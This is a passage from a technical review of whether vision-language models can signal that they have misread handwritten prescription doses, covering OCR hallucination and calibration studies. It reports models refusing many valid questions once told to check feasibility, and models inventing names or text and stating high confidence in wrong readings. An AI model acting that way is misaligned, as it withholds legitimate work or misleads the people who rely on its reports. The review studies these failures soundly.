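He and colleagues compute this separately for clear characters, unclear characters (partly hidden or unreadable) and the final answer. A weighted sum of the three also serves as the reward in training. They began with Qwen2.5-VL at 7 billion parameters, a fairly small model, and first trained it on worked examples that reason about which characters are visible. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question and each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$. The training standardises the rewards within the group:

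$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. For example, suppose the decimal point in "2.5 mg" is unreadable, so the target is "2 5 mg". An answer that fills in the point differs from the target by one character out of six and has a similarity of 0.83, while one that leaves the gap scores 1. If similarity were the whole reward and the group were split evenly between these two answers, the standardised values would be −1 for filling in the point and +1 for leaving the gap. Training would favour the gap, even though "2.5 mg" is what the doctor wrote. This teaches the model to leave spaces for unreadable text without teaching it to give a numerical confidence.

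| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.8% | 36.1% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9% | 34.6% | 33.5% |
| 7B model, worked examples only | 49.7% | 57.3% | 49.7% |
| 7B model, examples and rewards | 55.5% | 61.3% | 57.4% |

The trained model did much better than GPT-4o on unclear characters, and it already had most of this advantage after the worked examples. A model rewarded only for clear characters scored 44% on unclear ones, while one rewarded only for the final answer scored 54%. Training barely changed scores on ordinary, undamaged documents.

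But the gap between 61% and 36% probably overstates the difference in ability to recognise unreadable text. GPT-4o scored only 23% on clear characters, although it scored 163 out of 200 on a standard test of extracting information from documents. It can read clear text, so it may have lost much of the credit because its answers weren't in the format the scoring expected. The 7B model was trained on this kind of task, including on images from the same receipt collection that supplied part of the test.

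The score for unclear characters also combines two skills, since the model should transcribe partly hidden characters and leave out unreadable ones. We therefore can't tell from a score of 61% how often the model invents a character or how often it leaves out one that a person could read. Somebody setting up a prescription system would need both rates.

The abstract lists prescriptions among the test documents, but the results cover only the two existing collections and the cards, with no separate score for prescriptions.

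### Clear text that makes no sense

Other experiments keep the text legible but make it improbable. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) edited photographs of signs so that PULL became "PULLa" and MOTEL became "MMOTEL". Models still answered with the original words. The extra letters were plainly visible, so the models' prior must have overridden the image, which is a different failure from guessing at text they can't read.

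TextHalu-Bench has 1,730 samples, chosen because they contain isolated numbers, incomplete words or rare strings. GPT-4o scored 45.3 out of 100 and people scored 96.8. The models' prior toward familiar text explains only part of that gap, because many of the photographs also have low contrast or partly covered text. The models tested are also now old.

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. Liu and colleagues calculated how strongly each layer favoured the wrong token over the right one, and how much of its attention (the weighting that controls which parts of the input it draws on) fell on the text in the image. Layers with more attention on the text tended to favour the wrong token less, with rank correlations between −0.68 and −0.80. Some middle layers were more likely to predict the right token. A model that writes the wrong word may therefore still contain information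 about the right one, which a confidence score might be able to use.

Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, ran a cleaner version of this test on newer models. They altered about 5% of the characters on pages of sharp print, for instance by scrambling "problem" into "prbolem", and counted how often a model restored the original word. GPT-5.4-mini got 3.4% of the scrambled words wrong. It restored the original in about a quarter of those errors, or less than 1% of all scrambled words. Gemini 3 Flash made few errors and never restored the original. Recent models can apparently transcribe clear print quite faithfully, even when it makes no sense.

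The altered words also caused errors elsewhere on the page. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, misread 0.4% of words on unaltered pages, but 2.9% of the unaltered words on pages that also contained scrambled ones. Gemini 3 Flash's error rate rose only from 0.35% to 0.41%. If the same happens with prescriptions, an odd abbreviation could make a model more likely to misread a legible dose next to it.

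In a separate test on single words, Qwen3-VL-4B restored 8–10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, 3% of those with seven, and none of the longer ones. These percentages come from only 20 restored words. Doses are also short, but Lee and colleagues altered no numbers, so the finding may not apply to doses. "Prbolem" is recognizable as a misspelling of one word, but 25 is a valid number even if the correct dose is 2.5. Anything that biased the model towards a wrong dose would have to come from the drug name and the rest of the prescription.

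Telling the model not to correct anything reduced the extra errors by roughly 30–50% in the two small models tested, but it also raised Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on unaltered pages from 0.29% to 0.66%.

A fluent wrong word may come from the language prior or from misreading the image. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud et al., 2026) compared the probabilities that models gave each token with and without the image, using scans of printed Ancient Greek editions. If a wrong word stays likely without the image, the prior probably produced it. For olmOCR-2-7B, wrong words depended less on the image than confusions between similar-looking letters did, as the language-prior explanation predicts. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite pattern, so many of its fluent errors may have been misreadings. A confidence score based on removing the image would therefore have to be checked on each model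 separately.

### Why a low median error can hide invented names

*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested models on natural damage, which is messier than artificial damage. It used 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship, mostly typewritten and scanned from old black-and-white microfilm with heavy noise. Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode, where the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, had the lowest median CER of any system, at 1.7%, but its mean CER was 11.2%.

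A few failed pages can produce such a gap between the median and the mean. If the model has a CER of 1.7% on 90 of 100 pages and 96% on the other 10, where it skips nearly all the text, the median is 1.7% and the mean is 11.1%. DocTR, a traditional recogniser, had a much worse median of 5.7% but a slightly better mean of 10.2%. Anyone choosing between the two would want to know whether the failed pages are easy to spot.

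Gardella and colleagues describe four kinds of failure, of which incomplete transcription raises the character error rate (CER) most. The model skips part of the page or gets stuck repeating itself, often after a long row of dots. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026) found something similar when it artificially blurred text in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. DeepSeek-OCR's CER rose from 3.6% to 112%, while the CERs of the Qwen model and a traditional recogniser barely changed. A CER above 100% is only possible if the output is longer than the true text, so a simple length check would catch many of these failures.

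The other three kinds are harder to catch because they barely affect the CER:

- **Spelling correction.** Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelling "avejas" but left "permamentes" alone, so a reader can't assume that it either always corrects or never does.
- **Spurious additions.** Models wrote plausible words where nothing was readable, although the prompt told them to write "[ilegible]" for unreadable text. They also added names to lists that were perfectly clear.
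- **Semantic substitutions.** Models replaced one person or country with another. In most of these cases the original was clearly legible.

Gardella and colleagues say that models are especially likely to invent names and dates, because the surrounding text does little to determine them. In "the prisoner was taken to the hospital", the context makes "hospital" likely, so a model relying on its prior can often restore that word correctly if it's damaged. The context gives much less information about the prisoner's name. The prior still makes some names more likely than others, and a wrong name reads as naturally as the right one. They don't report error rates for names, dates or other numbers, so it's unknown how much these differ from other words.

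A dose has some of the same weakness, since several strengths usually fit the sentence equally well. When the microfilm was unreadable, different models invented different words, so comparing their outputs would have exposed the guess. The same comparison could miss a guessed dose, because a drug may have only two or three common strengths and several models could easily guess the same one.

### Detecting missing evidence without refusing everything

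A firmer instruction might help models that invent text even when they are allowed to write "[ilegible]". Zhou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested this in *Beyond Blind Compliance* with VeriOCRBench, a set of 1,800 questions about images such as forms, packaging and financial documents. Of these, 1,600 cannot be answered as asked, 200 for each of eight reasons. Two of the reasons concern visibility: the necessary text is too degraded to read, or it is covered or cut off. The rest involve problems such as a false statement in the question. The remaining 200 questions are valid, and a model that rejects one has refused wrongly.

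Each model answered every question twice, once with no special instruction and once after being told to check whether the task was possible. The table gives the share of questions each model rejected, first without the instruction and then with it.

| Model | Degraded text | Hidden text | Valid questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.5% → 95.0% | 5.0% → 67.5% | 0% → 9.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 51.0% → 98.0% | 12.5% → 83.0% | 0% → 11.5% |
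| Qwen3.5-397B | 27.5% → 98.5% | 3.0% → 87.5% | 0.5% → 14.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 9.5% → 99.5% | 5.0% → 99.0% | 0% → 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.5% → 41.0% | 15.5% → 39.5% | 17.0% → 79.5% |

Models usually answered questions about degraded text without the instruction, but most caught nearly all of it with the instruction. They can therefore often detect that evidence is missing but don't act on it by default. Hidden text was harder for most models to catch than blurred text, perhaps because blur is obvious and cropping may not be. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, rejected twice as many valid questions as degraded ones after the instruction, so something other than legibility must have caused many of its refusals.

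If a pharmacy had 1,000 dosing fields, 40 of them illegible, and GPT-5's rates for degraded text carried over, the model would flag 15 of the illegible fields without the instruction and guess the other 25. With the instruction, it would flag 38 and guess 2, but it would also leave 91 readable fields blank. For doses, the instruction seems worthwhile if somebody has time for the extra checks.

Milder wording, which asks the model to check only if needed, reduced GPT-4o's wrongful refusals from 15.5% to 2.5%, but also lowered its detection of impossible tasks from 81% to 61%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the milder wording improved both rates. Changing the wording is therefore a bit like adjusting a threshold, except that nobody can predict how large the effect of a given change will be.

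All of these rates may be somewhat too high, because GPT-4o judged the responses and, in a sample of 286, counted 136 as rejections where people counted 101. The images in the sample of valid questions weren't deliberately damaged, so the results don't show how often a model refuses text that is blurred but still readable, which is probably the more common case on handwritten prescriptions.

### From artificial blur to a doctor's handwriting

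When researchers blur, hide or alter text themselves, they know exactly what the right answer is and can change one thing at a time. These tests are also good at exposing failures. If a model writes a dose where a black box covers the number, there is little reason to trust it with illegible handwriting.

Passing a test with blurred or covered text is weak evidence that a model will recognize ambiguous handwriting. A hurried 1 that could be a 7 may have dark ink and sharp edges, so the image quality gives no sign of a problem. A model could learn to leave a gap wherever the image is fuzzy or covered, do very well on KIE-HVQA, and still read that 1 as a 7 with high confidence. Blurring a neatly printed word also doesn't reproduce the run-together letters, missing strokes and private abbreviations found in hurried handwriting.

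Even for printed pages, artificial damage doesn't predict the effect of real damage very well. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) scores models out of 100 on clean documents, digitally degraded ones and ones with real-world damage. Unlimited-OCR lost 2 points to digital damage and 16 to real damage, while GLM-OCR lost 9 points to digital damage and less than 2 to real damage. Models ranked by their resistance to artificial blur could therefore rank very differently on real photographs.

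*Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) found that altering text in ways that left it fully legible to people reduced models' accuracy from near-perfect to almost zero. So even if a character is labeled readable because a person can read it, we can't tell from the label whether a model is reading it or guessing.

The only direct evidence here on handwriting comes from a small test in *LinguDistill* (2026), which describes a training method that strengthens a small model's language ability. On 50 handwriting items, the model with the stronger language prior failed on 20, including 9 that a version with a weaker prior had read correctly. The method's developers think the prior has more influence when characters are unclear. That fits the mechanism, but 9 items are too few to measure the size of the effect.

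A better experiment would start from real prescriptions. Researchers could ask the prescribers for the true doses and have several pharmacists mark the fields they can't determine. They could then cover the dose on some of the legible prescriptions and run the model again. Any dose it returned for a covered field would come from the model's prior and the rest of the page, and the confidence scores for those doses would show how high a score can get when the dose is hidden.

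## Measurements of the confidence that models report

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. This can be done with any model, including commercial ones that don't reveal their token probabilities, and it takes only a few extra tokens. In most tests, the stated confidence is a little higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but the difference is often too small to be useful, and the confidence is usually too high overall. A few recent models do much better. Almost all of the evidence comes from exam-style questions, and there seems to be no published study of the confidence models state for each field of a handwritten clinical document.

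### Ways of asking

The most direct method is to ask the model for a percentage confidence with each answer. Jin and colleagues did this with invoices and order forms. Their prompt listed the fields, and for each field on the page they asked for a value and a whole number from 0 to 100. For the warfarin line, the model might answer such a prompt with a strength of "2.5 mg" and a confidence of 90.

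In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) had each model answer an exam question and then, in response to a second prompt, rate its confidence in that answer. The second prompt was a little confusing because it asked for the answer's "uncertainty" on a scale where 100 meant "definitely certain". A model that took "uncertainty" literally would have used the scale backwards.

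A third method makes the model consider alternatives. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, asked models to divide 100% among the four options of each question. A handwritten dose doesn't come with a list of options, so the model would have to propose possible readings itself, such as 70% for 2.5 mg and 30% for 25 mg.

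Labels such as "high", "medium" and "low" are easy to read but have no numerical meaning until somebody measures how often the doses with each label are right. Suppose 96% of the doses a model labels "high" are right, along with 85% of the "medium" ones and 60% of the "low" ones. Those shares can then serve as probabilities for that model on similar documents. But if 96% isn't good enough for warfarin, there is no stricter cutoff than "high", and a person would have to check every dose.

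Finally, the prompt can allow the model to answer "I don't know". This produces a decision instead of a score, and the model may decline for reasons other than doubt. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some about the exact words of well-known books. Those questions accounted for most of the refusals, and most of those refusals concerned copyright. A model could likewise leave a dose blank because of a rule about medical advice, even if the handwriting is clear.

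### Why the numbers are round and high

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions from US medical licensing exams. Typical reported confidence ranged from 90 for one of the Llama models to 100 for GPT-3.5, and the models nearly always chose multiples of 5.

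A likely reason is that the model generates its confidence the same way as the rest of its text. When people write down how sure they are, they often choose numbers like 90 or 95, so those numbers are likely to follow the word "confidence". The prompt may also have an effect, since the one Jin and colleagues used includes a template in which the confidence is 90, and a model might copy that number instead of judging the field.

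The format in which a model reports its confidence seems to matter too. When Omar and colleagues made GPT-4o divide 100% among four options, its average confidence was only 63%. In the licensing exam test, all nine models, including GPT-4o, typically gave 90 or more. The questions were different, and GPT-4o got more of the licensing questions right (89% against 74%), but that alone doesn't explain such a large gap in confidence.

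Clustering limits how well a threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones. If 400 of 500 doses have a confidence of 95, any threshold must accept or reject all 400 together. For GPT-3.5, the best threshold that Bentegeac and colleagues could find accepted 95% of its right answers and 91% of its wrong ones. GPT-4o did better, with a threshold that accepted 66% of right answers and 26% of wrong ones. GPT-4o got 89% of the questions right, so this threshold gives a coverage of about 62% and a selective risk of about 5%, compared with a risk of 11% if every answer were accepted.

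Not every model clusters in this way. In ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole scale and was right more often when its confidence was higher. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite nearly always reported a confidence of either about 25%, the chance of guessing right among four options, or between 80% and 100%.

A model that reasons before answering may still report a confidence that doesn't reflect its reasoning. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence of vision-language models with and without access to their own reasoning. The confidence depended little on what the reasoning contained, and a model could correct itself repeatedly, reach the wrong answer and still report high confidence. Training meant to improve calibration sometimes made this worse. A model reading a prescription might therefore write that the second digit of the dose is unclear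 and then report a confidence of 95 for the dose.

### Vision-language models on general questions

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (May 2025) ran the broadest study of stated confidence in vision-language models, *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* They tested commercial and open models on university-level questions about images, questions about videos, factual questions and mathematics with diagrams. They asked each model to reason step by step, then give an answer and its confidence as a percentage. The table shows results for five of the models on MMMU-Pro, which covers many university subjects, and MathVista, which covers mathematics.

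| Model | How it reasons | MMMU-Pro accuracy | MMMU-Pro ECE | MathVista accuracy | MathVista ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | With images | 73.7% | 0.047 | 50.0% | 0.242 |
| o4-mini | With images | 68.7% | 0.174 | 48.5% | 0.388 |
| o1 | In text | 70.4% | 0.245 | 46.7% | 0.474 |
| GPT-4.1 | Only when prompted | 65.0% | 0.321 | 47.9% | 0.485 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Only when prompted | 53.8% | 0.392 | 49.9% | 0.466 |

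Most models were badly overconfident. The two that can work with the image while they reason did best, and their greater accuracy doesn't fully explain why. On MathVista, all five models got about half the questions right, yet o3's calibration error was half that of GPT-4.1. OpenAI, which makes both of these models, hasn't explained in detail how they work, so it's unclear what made the difference.

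Xuan and colleagues also gave models the same problems once as text and once as images. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-VL 72B had an ECE of 0.008 on text and 0.353 on images. It got only 60% of the image problems right, so its average confidence on them was probably about 95%. It solved far fewer problems from images but stayed nearly as confident. Models may be similarly overconfident when they read prescriptions, which they also receive as images.

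Changing the prompt helped only a little. In one method, the model first described the image and gave its confidence in the description, then solved the problem. For Qwen2.5-VL 72B, this reduced the ECE across all subjects from 0.431 to 0.365. Accuracy also rose by 3.3 points, which in an overconfident model could by itself account for about half of the drop in ECE. Asking for several candidate answers, each with its own confidence, raised the ECE slightly, from 0.431 to 0.447.

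The best models have improved since then, at least on text. In ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as the one person who took the test (0.105). Gemini got 82.7% of the questions right, so reporting 82.7% confidence every time would have given it a Brier score of 0.143. Its actual confidence scores therefore helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But five of the 15 models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting the true 25% chance of being right.

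A quarter of those questions could be answered only by someone who had been there, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Models could identify these questions from their wording and usually gave 25%, which helps their Brier scores. The question "What is the dose?" is worded the same whether or not the handwriting is legible, so a model has to detect illegible writing from the image.

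Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to the standard setting also improved its Brier score, from 0.141 to 0.117, but high effort brought no further gain (0.121).

### Calibration and ranking in medical tests

The test by Omar and colleagues shows how a score can match average accuracy and still be useless for finding errors. They gave twelve models 655 questions from medical licensing exams, each in three wordings. The models' mean confidence was 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. (The results listed for each model average slightly lower, at 74.4% and 72.8%, but the gap is about the same.)

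Qwen2-72B's average confidence (57.7%) nearly matched its accuracy (57.8%), but barely differed between right and wrong answers. Its confidence averaged 58.6% on right answers and 56.5% on wrong ones, with a standard deviation of about 19 points in each group. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. The same calculation gives about 0.60 for GPT-4o, whose average confidence was 5.4 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

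The more accurate models tended to be less confident. Qwen2-7B got 46% of the questions right but was more confident on average than GPT-4o. If two models read a dose differently, choosing the more confident reading could therefore favour the less accurate model.

Boie and colleagues tested six newer models, which look much better calibrated than these old ones. Each model answered 2,000 questions from Indian medical exams, 100 in each of 20 specialties. The ECE was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.063 for GPT-5, 0.091–0.094 for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5, and 0.127 for GPT-4o. Some of this error is due to chance, because even a perfectly calibrated model with 90% accuracy would typically show a gap of 2 points or more between its confidence and its accuracy on 100 questions.

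But low calibration errors were easy to achieve on this test. The models got 85–91% of the questions right, so a model that gave a confidence of 90 every time would have been well calibrated. Boie and colleagues don't report AUROC or any other measure of ranking, so their results don't show whether the models gave lower confidence to their wrong answers than to their right ones.

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) measured both calibration and ranking on a much harder task. It used 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean ultrasound society, with images and a few words about the patient. Three of the models it tested also appear in the exam study.

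| Model | Exam accuracy | Exam ECE | Ultrasound accuracy | Ultrasound ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 48.9% | 0.340 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 67.0% | 0.176 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 43.6% | 0.468 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best calibrated of the six models on the exams, but its calibration error was more than five times as high on ultrasound. The models rated their confidence after answering in the exam study and with the answer in the ultrasound study, which may explain some of the difference. The main reason is probably that accuracy fell much further than confidence. Calibration error measured on easy material is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave on hard material, and the same should be true of neat and messy handwriting.

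Each model in the ultrasound study answered every case 20 times, which allowed Han and colleagues to compare stated confidence with agreement scores. One of these uses entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread. If a share $p_i$ of the answers goes to option $i$, and there are $k$ options, the score is

$$R = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 k}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

With five options, 20 identical answers score 1, while 12 answers for A and 8 for B score 0.58. If the 8 are split evenly between B and C, the score drops to 0.41, although A still has 60% of the answers.

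They also combined the two kinds of evidence by multiplying each option's share of the answers by its average stated confidence. If 12 of the 20 answers are A, with an average confidence of 80%, A's combined score is 0.6 × 80%, or 48%. They used the highest combined score as the confidence.

| Model | Stated confidence: ECE | Stated confidence: AUROC | Entropy score: ECE | Entropy score: AUROC | Combined: ECE | Combined: AUROC |
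|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.208 | 0.532 | 0.119 | 0.779 | 0.122 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 0.176 | 0.719 | 0.140 | 0.755 | 0.098 | 0.767 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.340 | 0.706 | 0.266 | 0.671 | 0.192 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 0.468 | 0.597 | 0.377 | 0.576 | 0.356 | 0.629 |

The stated confidence scores here come from each model's first answer. Claude's scores were far too high but ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, so lowering them all could make them useful. Gemini's scores were better calibrated, but their AUROC was close to chance, and no rescaling could fix that. Someone choosing a model by ECE alone would pick Gemini, whose scores were worse at ranking answers.

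These figures are uncertain because they come from only 94 cases. The 95% interval for Gemini's AUROC runs from 0.44 to 0.63. When Han and colleagues averaged the models' stated confidence over repeated answers, Gemini's AUROC rose to 0.661 but Claude's fell from 0.706 to 0.636, so these changes may be mostly noise.

For all four models, the first stated confidence also had a worse Brier score than a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy. Gemini scored 0.229, against 0.190 for a constant 74.5%. GPT-5 came closest to matching its constant, at 0.230 against 0.221. Setting the constant requires knowing the accuracy in advance, but anyone who has tested a model on similar documents knows it roughly.

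The entropy score was better calibrated than stated confidence for every model, but it ranked answers clearly better only for Gemini. The combined score looks like the best of the three, but Han and colleagues devised it after collecting the data and haven't tested it on new cases. It also multiplies two numbers that can't exceed 1, so it is never higher than either, and lowering the scores of overconfident models almost always improves their calibration. Repeating each case 20 times is also slow, taking Gemini about 18 minutes per case, compared with 55 seconds for a single answer.

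### From answering questions to reading doses

Some of these findings should carry over to transcription, because the models write their confidence in the same way whatever the task. Jin and colleagues also found the same weakness on business documents, where stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.74 across three collections and two models. To keep errors to at most 10% of accepted fields, they could accept only 0.1–7.0% of all fields using stated confidence alone. A high threshold doesn't help if many wrong values also have very high scores.

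Many of those errors may not have been misreadings, though. In one case a model gave an invoice's print time as the issue date, with a confidence of 0.94. It had apparently read the date correctly but put it in the wrong field. A model could do the same with a prescription by entering the number of tablets to dispense as the dose. Its confidence might reasonably estimate whether it had read the number correctly, but not whether the dose was right.

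Better models may report much more reliable confidence scores. *Can You Trust the Confidence?* (2026) introduces *ConfBench*, a test set of documents with 20 kinds of artificial damage, and compares the confidence of seven models in more than 70,000 extracted values. The models ranged from nearly perfectly calibrated to severely overconfident. Within the Claude family, more capable models gave better confidence scores, and giving models machine-read text along with the image also helped. This test is more relevant to reading prescriptions than any exam is, even though the damage is artificial.

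In the exam study, average ECE ranged from 0.041 on skin diseases to 0.141 on social and preventive medicine. Calibration probably varies with content in prescriptions too, and might differ, for example, between drug names and "as needed" instructions.

The calibration errors and AUROCs don't apply to handwritten doses, and a model's uncertainty about a dose is also likely to work differently from its uncertainty about an exam question. An exam question lists the alternatives, so a model that is uncertain between B and C has both in its prompt. When it reads "25 mg", nothing in the prompt suggests that 2.5 mg is another possibility. If the vision encoder missed the decimal point, the language model may have no basis for uncertainty.

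Plausibility is also a better guide in an exam than in transcription. Favoring the answer that makes the most medical sense usually helps a model choose correctly in an exam, so it is reasonable for its confidence to rise with plausibility. In transcription, the most plausible dose is wrong whenever the doctor prescribed an unusual one. A model that corrects what it reads, as some did in the tests by Lee and colleagues, might be especially confident because the corrected text looks more normal than the original.

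However, bad handwriting is often visibly bad, whereas a medical question may give no sign that the model lacks the knowledge to answer it. Jacobs and colleagues found that people's legibility ratings tracked the accuracy of GPT models on medication lists, so a model that could judge legibility as people do would have useful information about its own errors. In the instruction experiments by Zhou and colleagues, several models recognised badly degraded text when told to check for it. Asking a model how legible a dose is might therefore work better than asking how sure it is.

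*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) describes an older test of GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on images with noise, blur or heavy compression. As the damage got worse, the calibration error rose and the models remained overconfident, although they could presumably detect the damage. Refusing more often improved calibration.

### What a direct test would need

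A direct test could use the same material as an experiment with covered doses, namely real prescriptions with the true doses supplied by the prescribers and a legibility label for every field. The labels that Somil and colleagues use would be a good starting point if extended to drug strengths and to handwriting that nobody can read conclusively.

The model should give a separate confidence for each field, because a single score for the page can hide errors. The text recogniser in *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* averages confidence over all characters, so one garbled drug line barely changes the page's score. Of 15 photographs in which the system found no prescription line, 11 still passed the confidence threshold.

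*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends reporting calibration separately for errors of different seriousness. For prescriptions, that means separating a tenfold dose error from a wrong duration, and reporting AUROC and selective risk for dosing fields alone, since a model could get a good overall AUROC just by being less confident about addresses than about drug names.

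The precision of an AUROC estimate depends more on the number of errors than on the number of fields. If a model reads 1,000 doses and gets 50 wrong, an AUROC of 0.70 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.77. That would be narrow enough to distinguish a useful score from chance, but not to choose between two similar prompts. A strong model might make so few errors on neat prescriptions that researchers would have to include many difficult ones. They would then have to report results for easy and difficult handwriting separately, because the mix would no longer match what a pharmacy receives.

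The test should compare several ways of asking for a confidence score on the same images, and change the example number in the template to see whether the model copies it. It should also separately count the medicines that the model skips, because they have no confidence score.

Stated confidence should also be compared with simple rules, and there is little point in asking for it if it predicts errors no better than they do. One rule could assign every dose the model's average accuracy, and another could assign each dose the average for its type of instruction. On the Dutch lists, GPT-4.1 misread "as needed" entries far more often than simple ones, so the second rule might rank errors quite well without using any information from the handwriting.

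## Comparing other signals of a misreading

A model's stated confidence is one possible sign that it has misread a dose, but it was a weak sign on business documents. Software can also use the probabilities the model assigned to the text it produced, repeat the reading, run a second model, inspect the model's internal states, or check the drug against a list.

| Signal | What it needs | Extra cost per prescription |
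|---|---|---|
| Token probability | A model that reveals its probabilities | Almost none |
| Repeated sampling | Any model whose output can vary | One run per sample |
| Altered views of the image | Any model | One run per view |
| Agreement between models | At least two models | One run per added model |
| Probe on internal states | An open model and labelled examples for training | Almost none after training |
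| Drug-list check | An up-to-date list of products | Almost none |

The studies of drug lists used real prescriptions. Most of the other evidence comes from printed words, scanned pages, charts and exam questions, so it is more useful for understanding how the signals fail than for estimating their error rates on handwritten doses.

### Token probability and the doubtful digit

The cheapest signal is the probability the model gave each token as it wrote it. Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, combine the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ of an answer's tokens with the geometric mean:

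$$s = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

The earlier four-token strength, with one digit at 0.50 and the rest at 0.99, scored 0.83 this way. If the same digit is part of a 20-token line with the drug name and instructions, the score rises to 0.96, because the other 19 tokens are all at 0.99. The line would score 0.99 without a doubtful token, so a threshold of 0.95 would accept it with or without one. For a dosing field, it seems better to take the lowest probability among the digits, the decimal point and the unit, which requires software to work out which tokens belong to which field.

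The probability of the chosen token also doesn't show what the alternatives were. A digit at 0.50 is in serious doubt if another digit has 0.45, but less so if the remaining probability is spread over dozens of tokens. *Digitizing Nepal's Written Heritage* (2025), which covers handwritten Old Nepali manuscripts, therefore compares the two most likely tokens at each step. This flagged 236 of the recogniser's 941 wrong tokens and missed the other 705 (75%). For 127 of the flagged errors, the right token was among the top three, so software could have shown it to a reviewer.

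That detection rate is poor, and it may be no better for prescriptions, because a model that misses a decimal point or misreads the drug name can give the wrong strength a very high confidence score.

### What repeated sampling measures

In repeated sampling, the model reads the same image several times with some randomness in its choice of tokens. Yao and colleagues drew five samples and scored an answer $a$ by its average character accuracy (CA) against the samples $a_1, \dots, a_k$:

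$$s = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{CA}(a, a_i)$$

Averaging the character similarity between the answer and each sample works better for sentences than for doses. Suppose the answer is "2.5 mg", and of the five samples, three are "2.5 mg" and two are "25 mg". The two doses differ by one character in six, so the score is 0.93, even though the samples are split three to two over a tenfold difference. Counting exact matches gives 0.6, which reflects that split much better.

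Exact matching also avoids splitting the probability between "2.5 mg" and "2.5mg", because software that ignores spaces can count them as the same dose. But five samples can give only a few different scores, and most fields will probably tie at 1. This limits how finely a threshold can separate fields, just as clustering does for stated confidence.

More fundamentally, sampling again from the same image uses the same probabilities and adds no information from the page. If the model gives a wrong dose a probability of 0.6, all five samples will return that dose only 8% of the time, so sampling will usually reveal the doubt. At a probability of 0.97, all five will agree on the wrong dose 86% of the time.

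### Probes on internal states

A model may have information about its own errors that never reaches its output. A probe is a small classifier that tries to find it. As the model writes an answer of $m$ tokens, each layer $\ell$ computes a list of numbers $h_j^{(\ell)}$, called a hidden state, for every token $j$. Yao and colleagues average these over the answer:

$$\bar{h}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j^{(\ell)}$$

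They then train a separate classifier for each layer on answers marked right or wrong. Their best method takes a majority vote of the classifiers for the five layers that did best on validation data. It needs only one run of the model but requires access to the hidden states, which rules out most commercial models. Averaging over the answer could also dilute the evidence from one doubtful digit, as it does with token probabilities.

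The tests used two open models and four datasets of questions about text in images. OCRBench v2 covers many kinds of reading task; SEED-Bench-2-Plus has charts, maps and web pages; HierText has text in photographs and documents; and EgoTextVQA has driving videos. The measure was abstention accuracy, the share of questions on which the system either answered when the model was right or abstained when the model was wrong.

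Abstention accuracy gives a system that always abstains credit for every question the model would have got wrong, so a poor signal can still score fairly well. We can calculate this baseline from the published results by subtracting effective reliability, which is the share of questions answered correctly minus the share answered wrongly, from abstention accuracy. The difference is the share of all questions that the model got wrong, which is what always abstaining would score. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

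| Benchmark | Always abstain | Stated confidence | Token probability | Repeated sampling | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench v2 | 0.56 | 0.592 | 0.665 | 0.677 | 0.789 |
| SEED-Bench-2-Plus | 0.50 (probe: 0.42) | 0.654 | 0.667 | 0.636 | 0.763 |
| HierText | 0.50 (probe: 0.56) | 0.536 | 0.663 | 0.625 | 0.709 |
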